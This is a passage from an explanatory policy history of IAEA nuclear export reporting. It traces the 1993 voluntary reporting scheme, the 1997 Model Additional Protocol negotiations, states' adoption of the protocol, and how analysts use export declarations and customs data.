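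| Legal force | Voluntary at first, with a protocol to follow | Universal reporting, which the Board declined to make an obligation | Voluntary |

### "Universal" against "voluntary"

GOV/2629 was still titled "Universal reporting system", and China, Mexico and Algeria objected at the Board's February 1993 meeting. They argued that "universal" misrepresented a voluntary arrangement and that "voluntary reporting mechanism" would be more accurate. The Secretariat conceded that the measure was voluntary but said universality was the ultimate goal.

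The word "universal" had acquired two meanings. Canada and other non-nuclear-weapon states had mainly used it to mean that the nuclear-weapon states should report too, instead of leaving the burden to countries that already accepted comprehensive safeguards. Critics thought it implied that every state would come under pressure to take part. A voluntary scheme could be universal in the first sense, since it was open to all, without obliging any state to report.

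The Chairman settled on "reporting scheme" instead of "system" or "mechanism". In its decision, the Board noted that participation would be voluntary and hoped that it would become universal. At the General Conference that September, China's delegate still spoke of "universal reporting mechanisms" and was pleased that they embodied the voluntary principle, according to the IAEA's *Record of the Ninety-Third Meeting* (1993). The delegate also said that China had undertaken in February to report its imports and exports of nuclear material. Australia urged all members to join the "universal reporting schemes".

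Most states accepted GOV/2629, some with conditions. Sweden wanted a one-year trial and Egypt a two-year trial. The Group of 77 asked for clear statements that the scheme was voluntary, provided for no verification and should not harm industrial development in developing countries. Its other demands concerned the list.

### Borrowing the suppliers' list

Export reports can be compared only if governments use the same definitions. If one state counts a complete centrifuge and another counts only its rotor, the Agency cannot tell whether their reports describe similar sales. The Secretariat's first plan left the list of items to be reported for the Agency to establish. In GOV/2589, the Secretariat combined the Trigger Lists of the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and added equipment for four uranium enrichment methods: laser, chemical exchange, electromagnetic (which Iraq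 had used) and plasma separation.

Because the Group of 77 had reacted badly to the suppliers' groups, the Secretariat did not name either group in GOV/2589. It called them "certain Member States" and "another group of States", though it cited the numbers of the Agency documents containing their lists.

By January 1993 the Secretariat had chosen the Nuclear Suppliers Group's Trigger List (INFCIRC/254/Rev.1/Part 1) as the list for reporting. Canada had argued the previous September that a new list was neither necessary nor useful. Suppliers' licensing officials already used the Trigger List, so they could report to the Agency without classifying the same goods twice.

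The harder question was what would happen when the suppliers changed their list. Under GOV/2629, states would have used the list "as amended from time to time", so a few governments could have altered an IAEA scheme at a private meeting. The United States proposed as a compromise that changes take effect automatically unless participating governments objected within six months.

The Chairman at first included the American idea in the summing-up of the debate, but with a provision that a state that rejected a change could go on reporting under whichever list it found acceptable. This would have kept the scheme up to date for most participants, but different states could have ended up reporting different items. It did not satisfy the Group of 77, whose members wanted the Board to approve the list first.

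After further bargaining, the Chairman changed the text. The Board would encourage states to use the suppliers' list as it stood, "as a practical measure and for reasons of convenience only". Any amendment for the purposes of the scheme would need the Board's approval.

This wording let the suppliers use a list they already knew, and let the developing countries use it without endorsing the group that had written it. The developing countries also gained a say over future changes, since some of them sat on the Board and none belonged to the group. But it also meant that the scheme's list would no longer follow the suppliers' list automatically, and the scheme's list soon fell behind.

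### What the scheme asked of states

The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of the Safeguards System* (1993) describes two levels of request. The Board *encouraged* states to report:

- exports and imports of nuclear material
- exports of specified equipment and non-nuclear material

It *invited* those that were willing to report:

- production of nuclear material
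- imports of specified equipment and non-nuclear material

The *Review* says that the revised proposal no longer referred to production of nuclear material. The IAEA account shows that the Board's decision still included production, as part of the weaker request.

For nuclear material, the reports were to supplement what safeguards agreements already required. They would cover, for instance, Canadian ore concentrate sold to the United States, which Canada's agreement did not require it to report. They would also cover ore concentrate for non-nuclear purposes, despite China's objection.

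The scheme had no existing reporting on equipment to supplement. The Community's offer is an example of what an equipment report might contain. Each government would write to the Agency within 60 days of the end of a quarter, listing the Trigger List items it had licensed for export outside the Community. It would give the destination, the recipient's name and the declared end use, though national law and confidentiality rules could restrict these details. The first reports would cover the period from 1 January 1993.

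These reports covered licences rather than shipments. A company may receive a licence and then lose the order, or deliver the goods in several parts over a year. The Agency would therefore hear of some goods that were never shipped, and would not learn from the report when the others had arrived. But a licence can precede the shipment by months, so a report could sometimes reach the Agency before the goods reached the buyer.

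The Community governments also promised to tell the destination countries' governments that they had issued the licences. This was fair to honest buyers, who would know what the Agency had learned about them, but it would also show dishonest buyers which of their purchases the Agency could see.

The public would not see the reports. Tim Eggar, a British minister, told Parliament in June 1993 that the trade department would send the equipment reports every quarter and that the government would respect commercial confidentiality. According to Hansard (1993), the official record of Parliament, the Agency had undertaken to give the information the same protection as information under a safeguards agreement.

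### What the Agency could do with a report

Suppose Germany had licensed the sale of 500 rotor tubes under the new scheme on 10 February 1994. The quarter ended on 31 March, so the German report would be due by 30 May. The Agency would compare the report with the buyer's declared nuclear programme. If the buyer had declared an enrichment plant of the right type, the sale would probably raise no question. If it had declared only a research reactor, the Agency would have an inconsistency to resolve.

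GOV/2629 allowed the Secretariat to carry out "follow-up activities" to clarify an inconsistency, but gave it no additional right to inspect. The Agency could ask Germany whether the company had shipped the tubes and ask the buyer where they were. It could not use the scheme to enter the factory that had received them, which the plan of January 1992 would have allowed.

The Agency kept its existing rights under the buyer's safeguards agreement, including the right to request a special inspection. The Board had reaffirmed this right in February 1992 but expected the Agency to use it only rarely. France understood the Board's text to mean that Blix could base such a request on all the information available to him, which would presumably include a voluntary export report. Other governments spoke only of "additional information".

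In practice, one export report would have been weak evidence for a step as serious as a special inspection. At least one government had suspected the Iraqi site at Al Tarmiya before the Gulf War, but the *Review* doubts that the Agency could have done much with this information, because it would have needed far stronger evidence to justify a special inspection. An export report that named a trading company in the capital would have given inspectors even less idea where to look. A government could also refuse, as North Korea did when Blix requested a special inspection of two suspected waste sites and again when the Board demanded it.

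If the exporter did not report the sale, the Agency would have no inconsistency to follow up. The scheme only invited the buyer to report its imports, so a buyer that did not report the 500 tubes would not have broken any commitment.

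## How equipment export reports became a legal duty

The voluntary scheme did not oblige any state to report equipment exports, and the Agency's existing agreements gave it no power to demand such reports. The Model Additional Protocol, which the Board approved on 15 May 1997, supplied that power. It is a template for protocols that states add to their safeguards agreements. Once a state's protocol is in force, it has a legal duty to report its exports of listed equipment and non-nuclear material. The list came from the voluntary scheme, with only its title changed.

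### Programme 93+2 and Committee 24

In December 1993 the Secretariat presented Programme 93+2, a review of safeguards named for its starting year and the two years allowed for producing proposals. It dealt mainly with undeclared nuclear work, the problem Iraq had exposed.

In June 1995 the Secretariat divided its proposals into two parts. Part 1 contained measures it could carry out under existing agreements, such as taking environmental samples at declared plants. Part 2 contained measures that needed new legal authority, including reports on equipment exports and a new request for information on domestic manufacturers of nuclear equipment.

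The Secretariat circulated two discussion drafts of a protocol, in December 1995 and February 1996, and a formal text, GOV/2863, in June 1996. On 14 June the Board set up a committee, usually called Committee 24, to turn this text into a model. All member states could take part, and 61 attended each of the first three sessions, according to the IAEA's 1997 report on the negotiation. The committee agreed on a text on 3 April 1997, after less than ten months. Brookhaven's *Creation of the Model Additional Protocol* (2010) attributes this speed to the negotiators having started with a relatively complete draft.

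### What the committee changed

In October 1996 the Secretariat told the committee that it wanted to turn the voluntary reports into a legal obligation, while allowing for the difficulties some states had in reporting. Under its draft, states would have reported mainly information about export licences, and only once a year. *The Negotiation of the Model Additional Protocol*, Brookhaven's account of the committee's work, reproduces the draft. A comparison with the final text shows that the committee made the exporter's duty stricter and the importer's lighter.

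| | Secretariat's draft, June 1996 | Model approved in May 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| What the exporting state reports | Licences it has approved; actual exports "where available" | Each actual export |
| Details | Item, destination, expected date where available | Item, quantity, location of intended use, date |
| Deadline | 31 March, for the previous calendar year | 60 days after the end of each quarter |
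| Imports | Reported "where available" | Confirmed when the Agency asks |
| Items covered | The voluntary scheme's list, plus anything else the Board specified | Annex II |
| Access to the place where an import went | Environmental sampling only | Access to resolve a question or inconsistency |

Spain wanted countries to report only export licences. China, with Iran's support, argued for reporting actual exports because a company with a licence does not always ship the goods. The Secretariat agreed that reports of actual exports were more useful, but it also asked for reports of licences granted and refused. Refusals would have shown what a country had tried and failed to buy. The final text does not cover licences granted or refused.

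Import reports divided the committee more evenly. Germany, Egypt, Switzerland and Spain proposed deleting the requirement, and Canada also opposed it. Nine states, including the United States, Britain and Nigeria, wanted to keep it. Austria wanted importers to tell the Agency how and where they would use each item. The United States suggested that importers report only on request. In January 1997 Germany and others narrowed this suggestion further, so that an importer would only confirm what an exporter had already told the Agency. The European Community had suggested this arrangement in 1992.

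This compromise spared importing governments a good deal of paperwork, but the Agency can ask an importer only about a shipment that another state has already reported. It has to find unreported exports in other ways. Goodman and Stern give the example of public trade data that show a nuclear-related export missing from the exporter's declaration.

### Why one list passed and the other did not

Annex II of the protocol lists the goods whose export a state must report. Annex I lists 15 activities, most of them the manufacture of such goods, and the state must describe the scale of operations at each location where they take place. If a company makes centrifuge rotor tubes and sells them abroad, the state must therefore describe the manufacturing under Annex I and report the exports under Annex II.

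The committee spent almost no time on the list in Annex II. In January 1997 Germany said the committee should accept the list as it stood. Austria pointed out that the Board had approved it in 1993 for the voluntary scheme, and that conferences of the Treaty's members had endorsed the suppliers' work on it. The Secretariat added that more experts had discussed the Trigger List, and at greater length, than any other list. The Chairman proposed deleting the word "voluntary" from its title, and nobody reopened the matter in April.

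Four years earlier, the Group of 77 had accepted the same list only "for reasons of convenience", to avoid endorsing the suppliers' group that wrote it. The list became part of a binding agreement anyway. By 1997 supporters of the list could call it the Board's own, and a footnote in Annex II still describes it that way, without mentioning the suppliers.

Annex I had no such history. It covered private factories that nuclear regulators did not generally supervise, so many governments would have had to collect the information for the first time. The Secretariat wanted each factory's annual production and capacity. Brazil considered this information sensitive, and Belgium expected companies to be reluctant to release actual production figures. The United States replied that a large gap between capacity and declared output might point to undeclared activities. Germany thought rough estimates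 would be enough to show such a gap. The committee settled on the phrase "scale of operations" and did not define it.

The committee also argued over whether to include maintenance. The Secretariat wanted to include it because a state that did not make sensitive equipment would still have to service it. Argentina, Egypt, Germany and Spain wanted maintenance removed, and the committee agreed.

The longest argument was about beryllium, boron-10 and tritium, which have both nuclear and other uses. Australia, Algeria, New Zealand and Austria wanted to include plants that extract tritium, which can increase the power of even a fairly simple fission weapon. Japan replied that tritium was a material for hydrogen bombs, which no state could build without first having an atomic bomb, so safeguards that prevented the atomic bomb would be enough. Japan did not address tritium's use in fission weapons,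 but the committee left out all three materials. The Chairman then encouraged states to report them voluntarily.

### What an exporting state must report

The duty appears in Articles 2.a.(ix) and 3 of the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), or INFCIRC/540. For each export of an Annex II item, the state must give:

- the identity of the item
- the quantity
- the location of intended use in the receiving state
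- the date of export or, "as appropriate", the expected date

The exporting state reports every quarter, within 60 days of the quarter's end. If the Agency asks the importing state to confirm an export, it also has 60 days to reply.

Governments file these reports after the export. A government that ships a reactor vessel on 1 January has until 30 May to report it, and by then the vessel may already be in place. Although the protocol mentions an "expected date", under the Agency's reporting guidelines governments give the date on which the export occurred or is believed to have occurred. The protocol gives the Agency no say over the sale.

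Annex II runs to 42 pages in seven categories:

| Category | Example of a reportable item |
|---|---|
| 1. Reactors and their equipment | A pressure vessel made to contain a reactor core |
| 2. Non-nuclear materials for reactors | Heavy water containing more than 200 kg of deuterium, to one country in 12 months |
| 3. Reprocessing plants and equipment | A remotely operated machine for chopping up used fuel |
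| 4. Fuel fabrication plants | Equipment that seals nuclear material inside its metal cladding |
| 5. Uranium enrichment plants and equipment | Centrifuge rotor tubes |
| 6. Heavy water production plants and equipment | A steel exchange tower 6 to 9 metres across, built for a particular heavy water process |
| 7. Uranium conversion plants and equipment | A system for turning uranium trioxide into uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in enrichment |

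Enrichment, which had a single line in the 1974 Trigger List, takes up about two-thirds of these pages. Many entries combine the "especially designed or prepared" test with technical limits. For example, a high-voltage power supply for electromagnetic separation needs a report only if it can run continuously, deliver at least 20,000 volts and 1 ampere, and hold its voltage to better than 0.01% for eight hours.

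The United States had warned the committee that phrases such as "designed for" and "intended for" make reporting depend on what the exporter believes, and preferred technical measurements. For example, Annex II specifies the purity and density of reactor-grade graphite but leaves each government to decide whether a particular shipment is for a reactor.

### A declaration for one export

Suppose that a German company ships 500 centrifuge rotor tubes on 12 May 2005 to Ruritania, the imaginary country in the Agency's own examples. Germany's declaration for the second quarter is due by 29 August. If it follows the IAEA's *Guidelines and Format for Preparation and Submission of Declarations* (2004), its main entries would look like this:

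| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| State | Germany |
| Protocol article | 2.a.(ix) |
| Declaration period | 2005-04-01 through 2005-06-30 |
| Declaration date | 2005-08-22 |
| Annex II paragraph | 5.1.1(b) |
| Identity of items | Centrifuge rotor tubes; maraging steel; 150 mm in diameter; serial numbers 0001 to 0500; maker's name and address |
| Quantity | 500 items |
| Location of intended use | Institute for Reactor Research, 12 Harbour Road, Strelsau, Ruritania |
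| Export date | 2005-05-12 |

The Agency's analysts can use the paragraph number to identify the exact kind of item and compare it with Ruritania's declared nuclear programme. An inspector could recognise the tubes by their serial numbers. The address should be that of the end user, which is more helpful than the name of a trading company. But Germany knows only what the buyer has told it, and the buyer could give a false address.

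The declaration does not include the price, licence, route or any middlemen. The protocol does not require Germany to tell Ruritania what it has reported, whereas the European Community's members had promised in 1992 to inform destination governments.

If Germany exported nothing on the list that quarter, it should still send a declaration marked "Nothing to declare". Under the voluntary scheme, a state that sent no report might have had no exports or might not have reported them. A missing quarterly declaration gives the Agency a reason to write to the government. The guidelines are only advice, and the protocol is what binds states, but nearly all the states that had submitted declarations before 2004 followed the guidelines.

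### What the duty leaves out

Dual-use items came closer to being included than they had in 1992. The Secretariat's discussion drafts of December 1995 and February 1996 had a separate category for "nuclear-related dual use equipment and material", with the items to be specified by the Board. GOV/2863 dropped the category but would still have let the Board specify further items. The Secretariat said it had none in mind yet but might later propose a limited number if experience showed that such reports would be useful and practical. The final text limits the duty to the items in Annex II, which the Board can amend.

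Germany therefore does not have to report when a German company sells Ruritania a flow-forming machine for making rotor tubes, although the machine could make tubes for years. The same gap affects whole plants. According to Annex II, a buyer can assemble ordinary pieces of equipment into a system especially designed for uranium conversion or heavy water production. Few of these pieces are available off the shelf, but a buyer that ordered them separately from several suppliers might avoid any reportable export.

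The duty also excludes technology, although Iraq had bought designs as well as equipment. A company that sold Ruritania the drawings for a centrifuge would have nothing to report under Annex II. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's own controls, by contrast, now cover technology and software.

Some reporting also remained voluntary. Under the guidelines, states need not report the same export twice, but the Agency still welcomes voluntary reports of information that the protocol does not require.

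The protocol also rules out the routine checks that the Secretariat had proposed in January 1992. Under Article 4, the Agency "shall not mechanistically or systematically seek to verify" what states declare. Inspectors do not follow each shipment to its destination, and they can visit there only if they have a specific question.

### What the Agency can do with a question

Suppose that Ruritania also has an Additional Protocol in force, and has declared one research reactor and no enrichment plant. The German report then creates an inconsistency. The Agency can follow it up in stages:

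1. It sends Ruritania the details of the German report and asks for confirmation. If it writes on 15 September, the reply is due by 14 November, six months after the tubes left Germany.
2. If Ruritania confirms that the tubes arrived, the Agency asks what they are for. It must normally give Ruritania a chance to explain before it requests access, unless the delay would defeat the purpose of the visit.
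3. If the explanation does not settle the matter, the Agency can request "complementary access" to the location that Ruritania has identified. It must give at least 24 hours' written notice, with its reasons.
4. Inspectors can look around, take swabs or other environmental samples, measure radiation, and examine relevant production and shipping records.

Ruritania can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others make weapons. Inspectors might then see the tubes but not the drawings beside them. These arrangements must not stop the Agency from resolving its question.

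A denial is harder to deal with. The right of access in step 3 applies to a location that the importing state has identified, so if the state replies "not received", the Agency may have no location it can visit under that provision. The Agency can ask Germany to clarify its report. It can also choose a location itself, such as the address in the German declaration, and ask to take environmental samples there. But unused rotor tubes leave no trace of uranium, and inspectors may use other methods there only if the samples do not resolve the question.

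Under the protocol, a state that is "unable" to provide access must instead make every reasonable effort to satisfy the Agency by other means. Even with these limits, the Agency can do much more than it could under the voluntary scheme.

If Ruritania had no protocol, it would have no duty under one to confirm the import or open the institute. Germany would still have to report the tubes, and Goodman and Stern point out that the Agency can learn something about a country from such a report that it could not learn otherwise.

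### How mandatory is "mandatory"?

Goodman and Stern call these reports mandatory, in contrast to the voluntary scheme. They bind a state once it has a protocol in force, but no state has to conclude one. After the Board's vote in May 1997, the Director General could only write to governments and invite them to conclude one. If a non-nuclear-weapon state with a comprehensive safeguards agreement accepts the invitation, it has to accept the whole protocol, including the inspectors as well as the export reports.

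Other states have more choice. India, Pakistan, Israel and Cuba, which had agreements covering only particular facilities or items, told the Board that the model protocol did not apply to them. India argued that the protocol was meant to find undeclared nuclear activities in countries that had promised to have none, and that India had made no such promise. This is a reasonable objection to inspections in India, but a less reasonable one to export reports, since these tell the Agency about the buyer. India could have reported its sales without declaring anything about its own programme.

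The nuclear-weapon states could choose which measures to accept. Non-nuclear-weapon states wanted to know their choices before approving the text, so the five governments set out their positions first at the meeting of 15 May. The IAEA's record of the meeting shows how much they differed:

| State | Export reports offered in May 1997 | Access offered to reported locations |
|---|---|---|
| United States | All Annex II exports | Yes, except where it touches activities of direct national security significance |
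| United Kingdom | Annex II exports to non-nuclear-weapon states | Yes |
| France | Information on its nuclear activities that relate to non-nuclear-weapon states | Yes |
| Russia | "Additional information" on nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states | None mentioned |
| China | Annex II exports to non-nuclear-weapon states | None mentioned; would answer requests for clarification |

France said that a nuclear-weapon state could not, by definition, be suspected of a clandestine weapons programme, so it could help most by being open about its dealings with other countries. By that reasoning, export reports suited the five nuclear-weapon states better than any other part of the protocol, and all five offered some. Switzerland regretted that only the United States had accepted the whole model, and said its parliament would wait for the five to turn their statements into agreements.

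The binding text of the US protocol includes a national security exception. As quoted by the NRC, the exception covers cases where applying the protocol would give the Agency access to activities "with direct national security significance", or to related locations or information. The United States signed the protocol on 12 June 1998, according to a US government account published by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group.

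Britain's current protocol is narrower than the model. The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the United Kingdom* (2018) requires the same four details for each export, on the same quarterly schedule and with the same 60-day deadline. It repeats the 1997 definitions of reactor equipment, heavy water and graphite. But it covers only exports to non-nuclear-weapon states, while the model covers every export. The government has to report a reactor coolant pump sold to India, which the Treaty counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state, but not the same pump sold to France or China. It has to confirm an import only if a non-nuclear-weapon state reported the export.

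The British duty is wider than the Model Additional Protocol in one respect. Britain must report large exports of early-stage uranium and thorium to non-nuclear-weapon states whatever their purpose, while the model covers only exports for non-nuclear use.

The two texts differ most on access. In a non-nuclear-weapon state, inspectors can visit nuclear sites to check that the state is not hiding nuclear material or activities there. The British protocol does not provide for visits for this purpose, since Britain is allowed to have a weapons programme. Inspectors can go to a reported location to resolve a question about Britain's declarations, or to make safeguards work better at the plants the Agency has selected. They can take environmental samples elsewhere in Britain only if the results would help them detect undeclared activities in a non-nuclear-weapon state.

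## Who reported, and what the reports revealed

A government can promise to report its exports and then send no reports or incomplete ones. Outsiders know fairly well how many governments have made this promise, but they know much less about how many reports arrive and very little about how complete those reports are, because the IAEA keeps the contents confidential.

| Arrangement | States committed | States that report | Completeness |
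|---|---|---|---|
| INFCIRC/207 reporting | Five, since 1991 | No public count | Tested by transit matching, with no public results |
| Voluntary Reporting Scheme | 35 and the European Union (2022) | Few (2022) | No public assessment |
| Additional Protocol | At least 146 (2026) | No public count of export declarations | Specialists describe common omissions but give no figures |

Only the five nuclear-weapon states had a reason to make the 1974 promise. The two later arrangements were open to far more states.

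### The voluntary scheme after thirty years

According to Goodman and Stern, the IAEA's safeguards report for 2022 recorded that 35 states and the European Union had committed to the Voluntary Reporting Scheme, but that few states had submitted reports. Fewer than one in five of the roughly 190 states with safeguards agreements had joined, and most of those were apparently not reporting.

Goodman and Stern infer that the Secretariat and the participants now think the Additional Protocol has replaced the scheme. That is a reasonable explanation for not reporting equipment exports under the scheme, since a state with a protocol generally has to report the same exports anyway. It would not explain why a participant without a protocol did not report, but the totals do not show whether any of the 35 is in that position.

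A figure from 2022 is also a poor guide to the years from 1993 to 1997, when the scheme was the only general channel for equipment reports. Goodman and Stern give no number of participants for that period, but they quote a 1997 speech in which Hans Blix praised the scheme and conceded that "it is voluntary and not all States participate". Blix hoped that the protocol would make such reports binding. He also expected this to have a side benefit, because states would then need some form of export control, if only to know what was crossing their borders.

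### Additional Protocols in force

In March 2004, almost seven years after the Board approved the model, 81 states had signed an additional protocol but only 39 had one in force (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, 2004). The number in force had reached 129 by May 2017 (Kovacic, Cain and colleagues, *Tools and Methodologies to Support Implementation of the IAEA's Additional Protocol*, 2017) and 143 by the end of 2024 (IAEA, *Conclusion of Additional Protocols*, 2024).

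The IAEA counted 144 states with additional protocols in force on 30 June 2025, out of 191 with safeguards agreements. The EU (2026) told the Board in June that Guinea and Somalia had brought protocols into force in 2026, which raises the total to at least 146.

The number of states joining fell from about seven a year between 2004 and 2017 to fewer than two a year between 2017 and the end of 2024. None of the 14 states that joined in the later period is a major exporter of nuclear equipment.

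The total matters less for export reporting than the dates on which the main exporters took on the duty. The IAEA list gives these dates for some of them:

| State | Signed | In force | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | September 1997 | December 1997 | 0.2 |
| Japan | December 1998 | December 1999 | 1.0 |
| Canada | September 1998 | September 2000 | 2.0 |
| China | December 1998 | March 2002 | 3.2 |
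| South Korea | June 1999 | February 2004 | 4.7 |
| Germany and France | September 1998 | April 2004 | 5.6 |
| Switzerland | June 2000 | February 2005 | 4.6 |
| Russia | March 2000 | October 2007 | 7.6 |
| United States | June 1998 | January 2009 | 10.6 |

Germany, France and the thirteen other states then in the European Union came under the reporting duty on the same day, because the Euratom states acted together. Until then, the Agency could learn of the export of a German centrifuge part or a French reactor vessel only if the government chose to report it. The same was true of American equipment until 2009.

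More than thirty states, by contrast, brought their protocols into force on the day they signed. The Holy See did so in September 1998. South Africa and Indonesia were also in this group, but most of the others had little or no nuclear industry. *The IAEA Additional Protocol* (Hirsch 2004) explains that a state with private manufacturers of nuclear equipment may need new laws and regulations before it can collect the information, while a state with few or no nuclear facilities can ratify and comply quickly. The early totals therefore included many states that had almost nothing to report.

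### The states that stayed out

About a quarter of the states with comprehensive safeguards agreements had no Additional Protocol in force in 2023. They included "a couple of States with substantial fuel cycle activities", according to *Panel Discussion* (Sevini, Rockwood and colleagues, 2023), which summarises a meeting of safeguards specialists from the European Commission, the IAEA and a Vienna research centre.

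The summary does not name the two, but Argentina and Brazil fit the description. Both run nuclear power reactors and have enriched uranium, and neither had signed a protocol by the end of 2024. Argentina also exports research reactors, and no protocol obliges it to report the equipment it sells with them. Its absence therefore affects what the Agency learns about other countries as well as about Argentina.

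Several other states with nuclear plants or plans are also missing from the IAEA list of protocols in force:

- Egypt, which is building power reactors, and Saudi Arabia, which plans to, had not signed.
- Belarus, which runs power reactors, signed in 2005 but had not completed the process. Nor had Malaysia, which signed in the same year, or Algeria, which signed in 2018.
- Syria had not signed either. In September 2026 the EU was still urging it to conclude a protocol, with questions about its past nuclear activities unresolved.
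- Israel, Pakistan and North Korea, which have nuclear weapons but are not among the Treaty's five nuclear-weapon states, had no protocols. India, the other state in that position, brought one into force in 2014.

### Why the United States took more than ten years

The United States signed its protocol on 12 June 1998, the day after the Board approved it. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee later said this signature was a significant factor in many non-nuclear-weapon states deciding early to accept their own protocols. Most of those states were bound by their protocols long before the United States was bound by its own.

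President George W. Bush sent the protocol to the Senate in May 2002, almost four years after signature. In November 2003, his administration sent Congress a draft law to carry it out. The Senate approved the protocol without dissent in March 2004, but Bush held back the last steps of ratification until Congress had passed the law, which it did in December 2006. The protocol entered into force on 6 January 2009.

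The law and the regulations under it were necessary because much of the information belonged to private companies, and the treaty between Washington and the Agency did not specify which forms those companies had to fill in, or when. The government also had to divide the work among several bodies, including the departments of State, Defense, Commerce and Energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Kovacic and colleagues describe a large programme of preparation and staff training between signature and entry into force.

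Much of the remaining effort went into security. According to Hirsch, the Senate attached two conditions, both about what inspectors might see. The first required the president to certify that, within 180 days of the protocol taking effect, rules for using the national security exception would be in force and staff at sensitive sites would have finished their counter-intelligence training. The second required the president to certify that officials would assess how vulnerable those sites were to inspection. In 2002 the American ambassador had already told the Agency that the United States would make "full and repeated use" of the exception.

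Neither condition had much to do with export reports. The government already licensed exports of nuclear equipment, so it had records of the sales. But export reporting was in the same agreement as the inspections, so it had to wait for them.

In February 2004 President Bush proposed that, by 2005, only states that had signed an Additional Protocol should be allowed to import equipment for civil nuclear programmes. The United States qualified because it had signed one, but it had no duty to report any exports for another five years.

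### Iran's protocol

Iran signed its protocol on 18 December 2003, ten months after acknowledging that a workshop of the Kalaye Electric Company was making centrifuge components. It never ratified the protocol but agreed to apply it provisionally, as if it were already in force. It stopped doing so in February 2006.

Iran began applying the Additional Protocol again on 16 January 2016, the day sanctions were lifted under its 2015 nuclear deal with the United States and other powers. According to a timeline by ABC17 News, the United States announced in May 2018 that it was leaving the deal, and Iran told the Agency in a letter of 15 February 2021 that it would stop applying the protocol's measures on 23 February.

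Iran had still not resumed applying the Additional Protocol in June 2026, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026). Since February 2021 it has sent no updated declarations under the protocol, and the Agency has carried out no complementary access. Inspectors also lost access that month to the workshops where Iran makes, assembles and tests centrifuges, and the Agency says it cannot provide any information on how many centrifuges Iran now has. Until Iran applies the protocol, the Agency will not be able to give credible assurance that the country has no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

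Ordinary inspections have also largely broken down since Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and again from February 2026. In the period covered by the June 2026 report, inspectors reached only the Bushehr power plant. Iran could end its provisional use of the protocol with a letter, although the IAEA considers this contrary to resolutions of the Security Council and the Board. But Iran's comprehensive safeguards agreement is in force, and the Director General maintains that Iran cannot suspend it under any circumstances. In September 2026 Iran's ambassador told the Board that Iran had reservations about the Director General's latest report (Najafi, 2026, *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*).

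Other states must still report exports to Iran under their own protocols, but the Agency can no longer count on Iran to confirm that an item arrived or show inspectors where it went. The Agency also learns little from the exporters' reports about centrifuges that Iran builds from parts made in its own workshops.

### How analysts use an equipment report

IAEA analysts review each source of information about a state separately and then compare the sources, giving more weight to detailed and reliable ones. They check one state's export and import declarations against another's, much as they match reports of nuclear material. Goodman and Stern describe these checks as a basic method that has helped the Agency detect anomalies and decide what to investigate.

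Analysts can also add up reports from several exporters. Suppose Ruritania, the Agency's imaginary state, has declared an enrichment plant with 1,000 centrifuges and replaces 100 rotor tubes a year, so it would need 1,400 tubes over four years. If companies in three countries each sell it 1,000 tubes, each exporting government sees an order that fits the declared plant. Only the Agency, which receives all three reports, can see that Ruritania has bought 1,600 more tubes than it seems to need. Sevini and colleagues say this kind of analysis may show that a state is buying or making more than its declared programme requires.

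The surplus would not prove that Ruritania had a secret plant, because it might be planning an expansion or have had an unusual number of breakages. The Agency would first ask for an explanation.

If Ruritania had no Additional Protocol, the exporters' reports might be the only official evidence of the purchases. Goodman and Stern say the reports are also useful for states with small quantities protocols, which excuse countries with little or no nuclear material from most routine reporting. Egypt, a more ordinary example, has no Additional Protocol and is buying power reactors from Russia, which offered in 1997 to tell the Agency about its nuclear exports to non-nuclear-weapon states. A Russian report of a reactor vessel for Egypt would mainly confirm what the Agency already knew, since Egypt must declare the reactor itself under its safeguards agreement. A report of equipment that did not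 belong in any declared plant would be far more valuable.

Export reports also help the Agency plan its work. It studies the routes by which a state could obtain material for a weapon, and a state that can already make or import enrichment equipment has more of these routes.

Few results have been published. Goodman and Stern write that the Agency has occasionally used export declarations, together with other data on trade and purchasing, to work out when certain activities started or stopped. In some cases the resulting timeline contradicted other information the Agency had. They name no country and do not say how much the export declarations contributed. This is good evidence that analysts use the reports, but it does not show that a report has ever exposed a secret programme.

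Reporting is weakest against smuggling, as one well-known case shows. In October 2003, Western governments acting on intelligence stopped a ship carrying centrifuge parts from a Malaysian factory to Libya. Neither Malaysia nor Libya had an Additional Protocol in force at the time, nor did Pakistan, where the network behind the sale originated. Even if all three had been bound by one, the sale would have been reported only if the network had disclosed it to a government willing to pass it on.

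### Comparison with customs data

Customs records give analysts a source that does not depend on what a government chooses to tell the IAEA. *Understanding nuclear trade*, by Versino, Cojazzi and Contini of the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, describes how this works. The Centre has helped the IAEA with trade data since 2007.

The most detailed trade data record individual transactions, sometimes with the names of the buyer and seller, a description of the goods, the quantity and the price. They exist for only some countries, and when the paper appeared they covered imports but not exports for the United States, Britain and Spain. Statistical data are available for many more countries. A United Nations database covered about 150 but gives only totals for each type of goods traded between each pair of countries.

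Both kinds of data use the Harmonized System, an international classification that sorts goods into about 5,000 groups, each with its own code. Some groups are narrow enough to be useful by themselves, such as the one for isotope-separation machinery. Most are much broader than the items on a nuclear control list, and a single item may fall under several codes. The Joint Research Centre built a tool called The Big Table that shows analysts which codes an exporter would probably use for a given item. The Agency's trade analysis unit was using it when the paper appeared.

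Pressure transducers are a good example of the difficulty. Some types can measure the pressure of uranium hexafluoride in a centrifuge plant, but they share a code with ordinary pressure gauges. Versino and colleagues separate them by price, using

unit value = value of the trade ÷ number of items

The controlled transducers cost about $1,000 each, more than ordinary gauges and less than the most sophisticated instruments. The researchers took two years of records of monthly exports to an unnamed country and kept only the entries with a unit value between $800 and $1,200. The remaining entries gave analysts a short list of shipments to ask about, but did not prove that anyone had sold a controlled transducer.

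The method works best when few items were traded, because a monthly total gives only an average price. If a country buys 10 controlled transducers at $1,000 each and 190 ordinary gauges at $50 each in the same month, the average is $97.50 and the filter misses the transducers. The filter can also raise a false alarm, because 10 gauges at $50 each and five laboratory instruments at $2,900 each average $1,000, the same price as the transducers.

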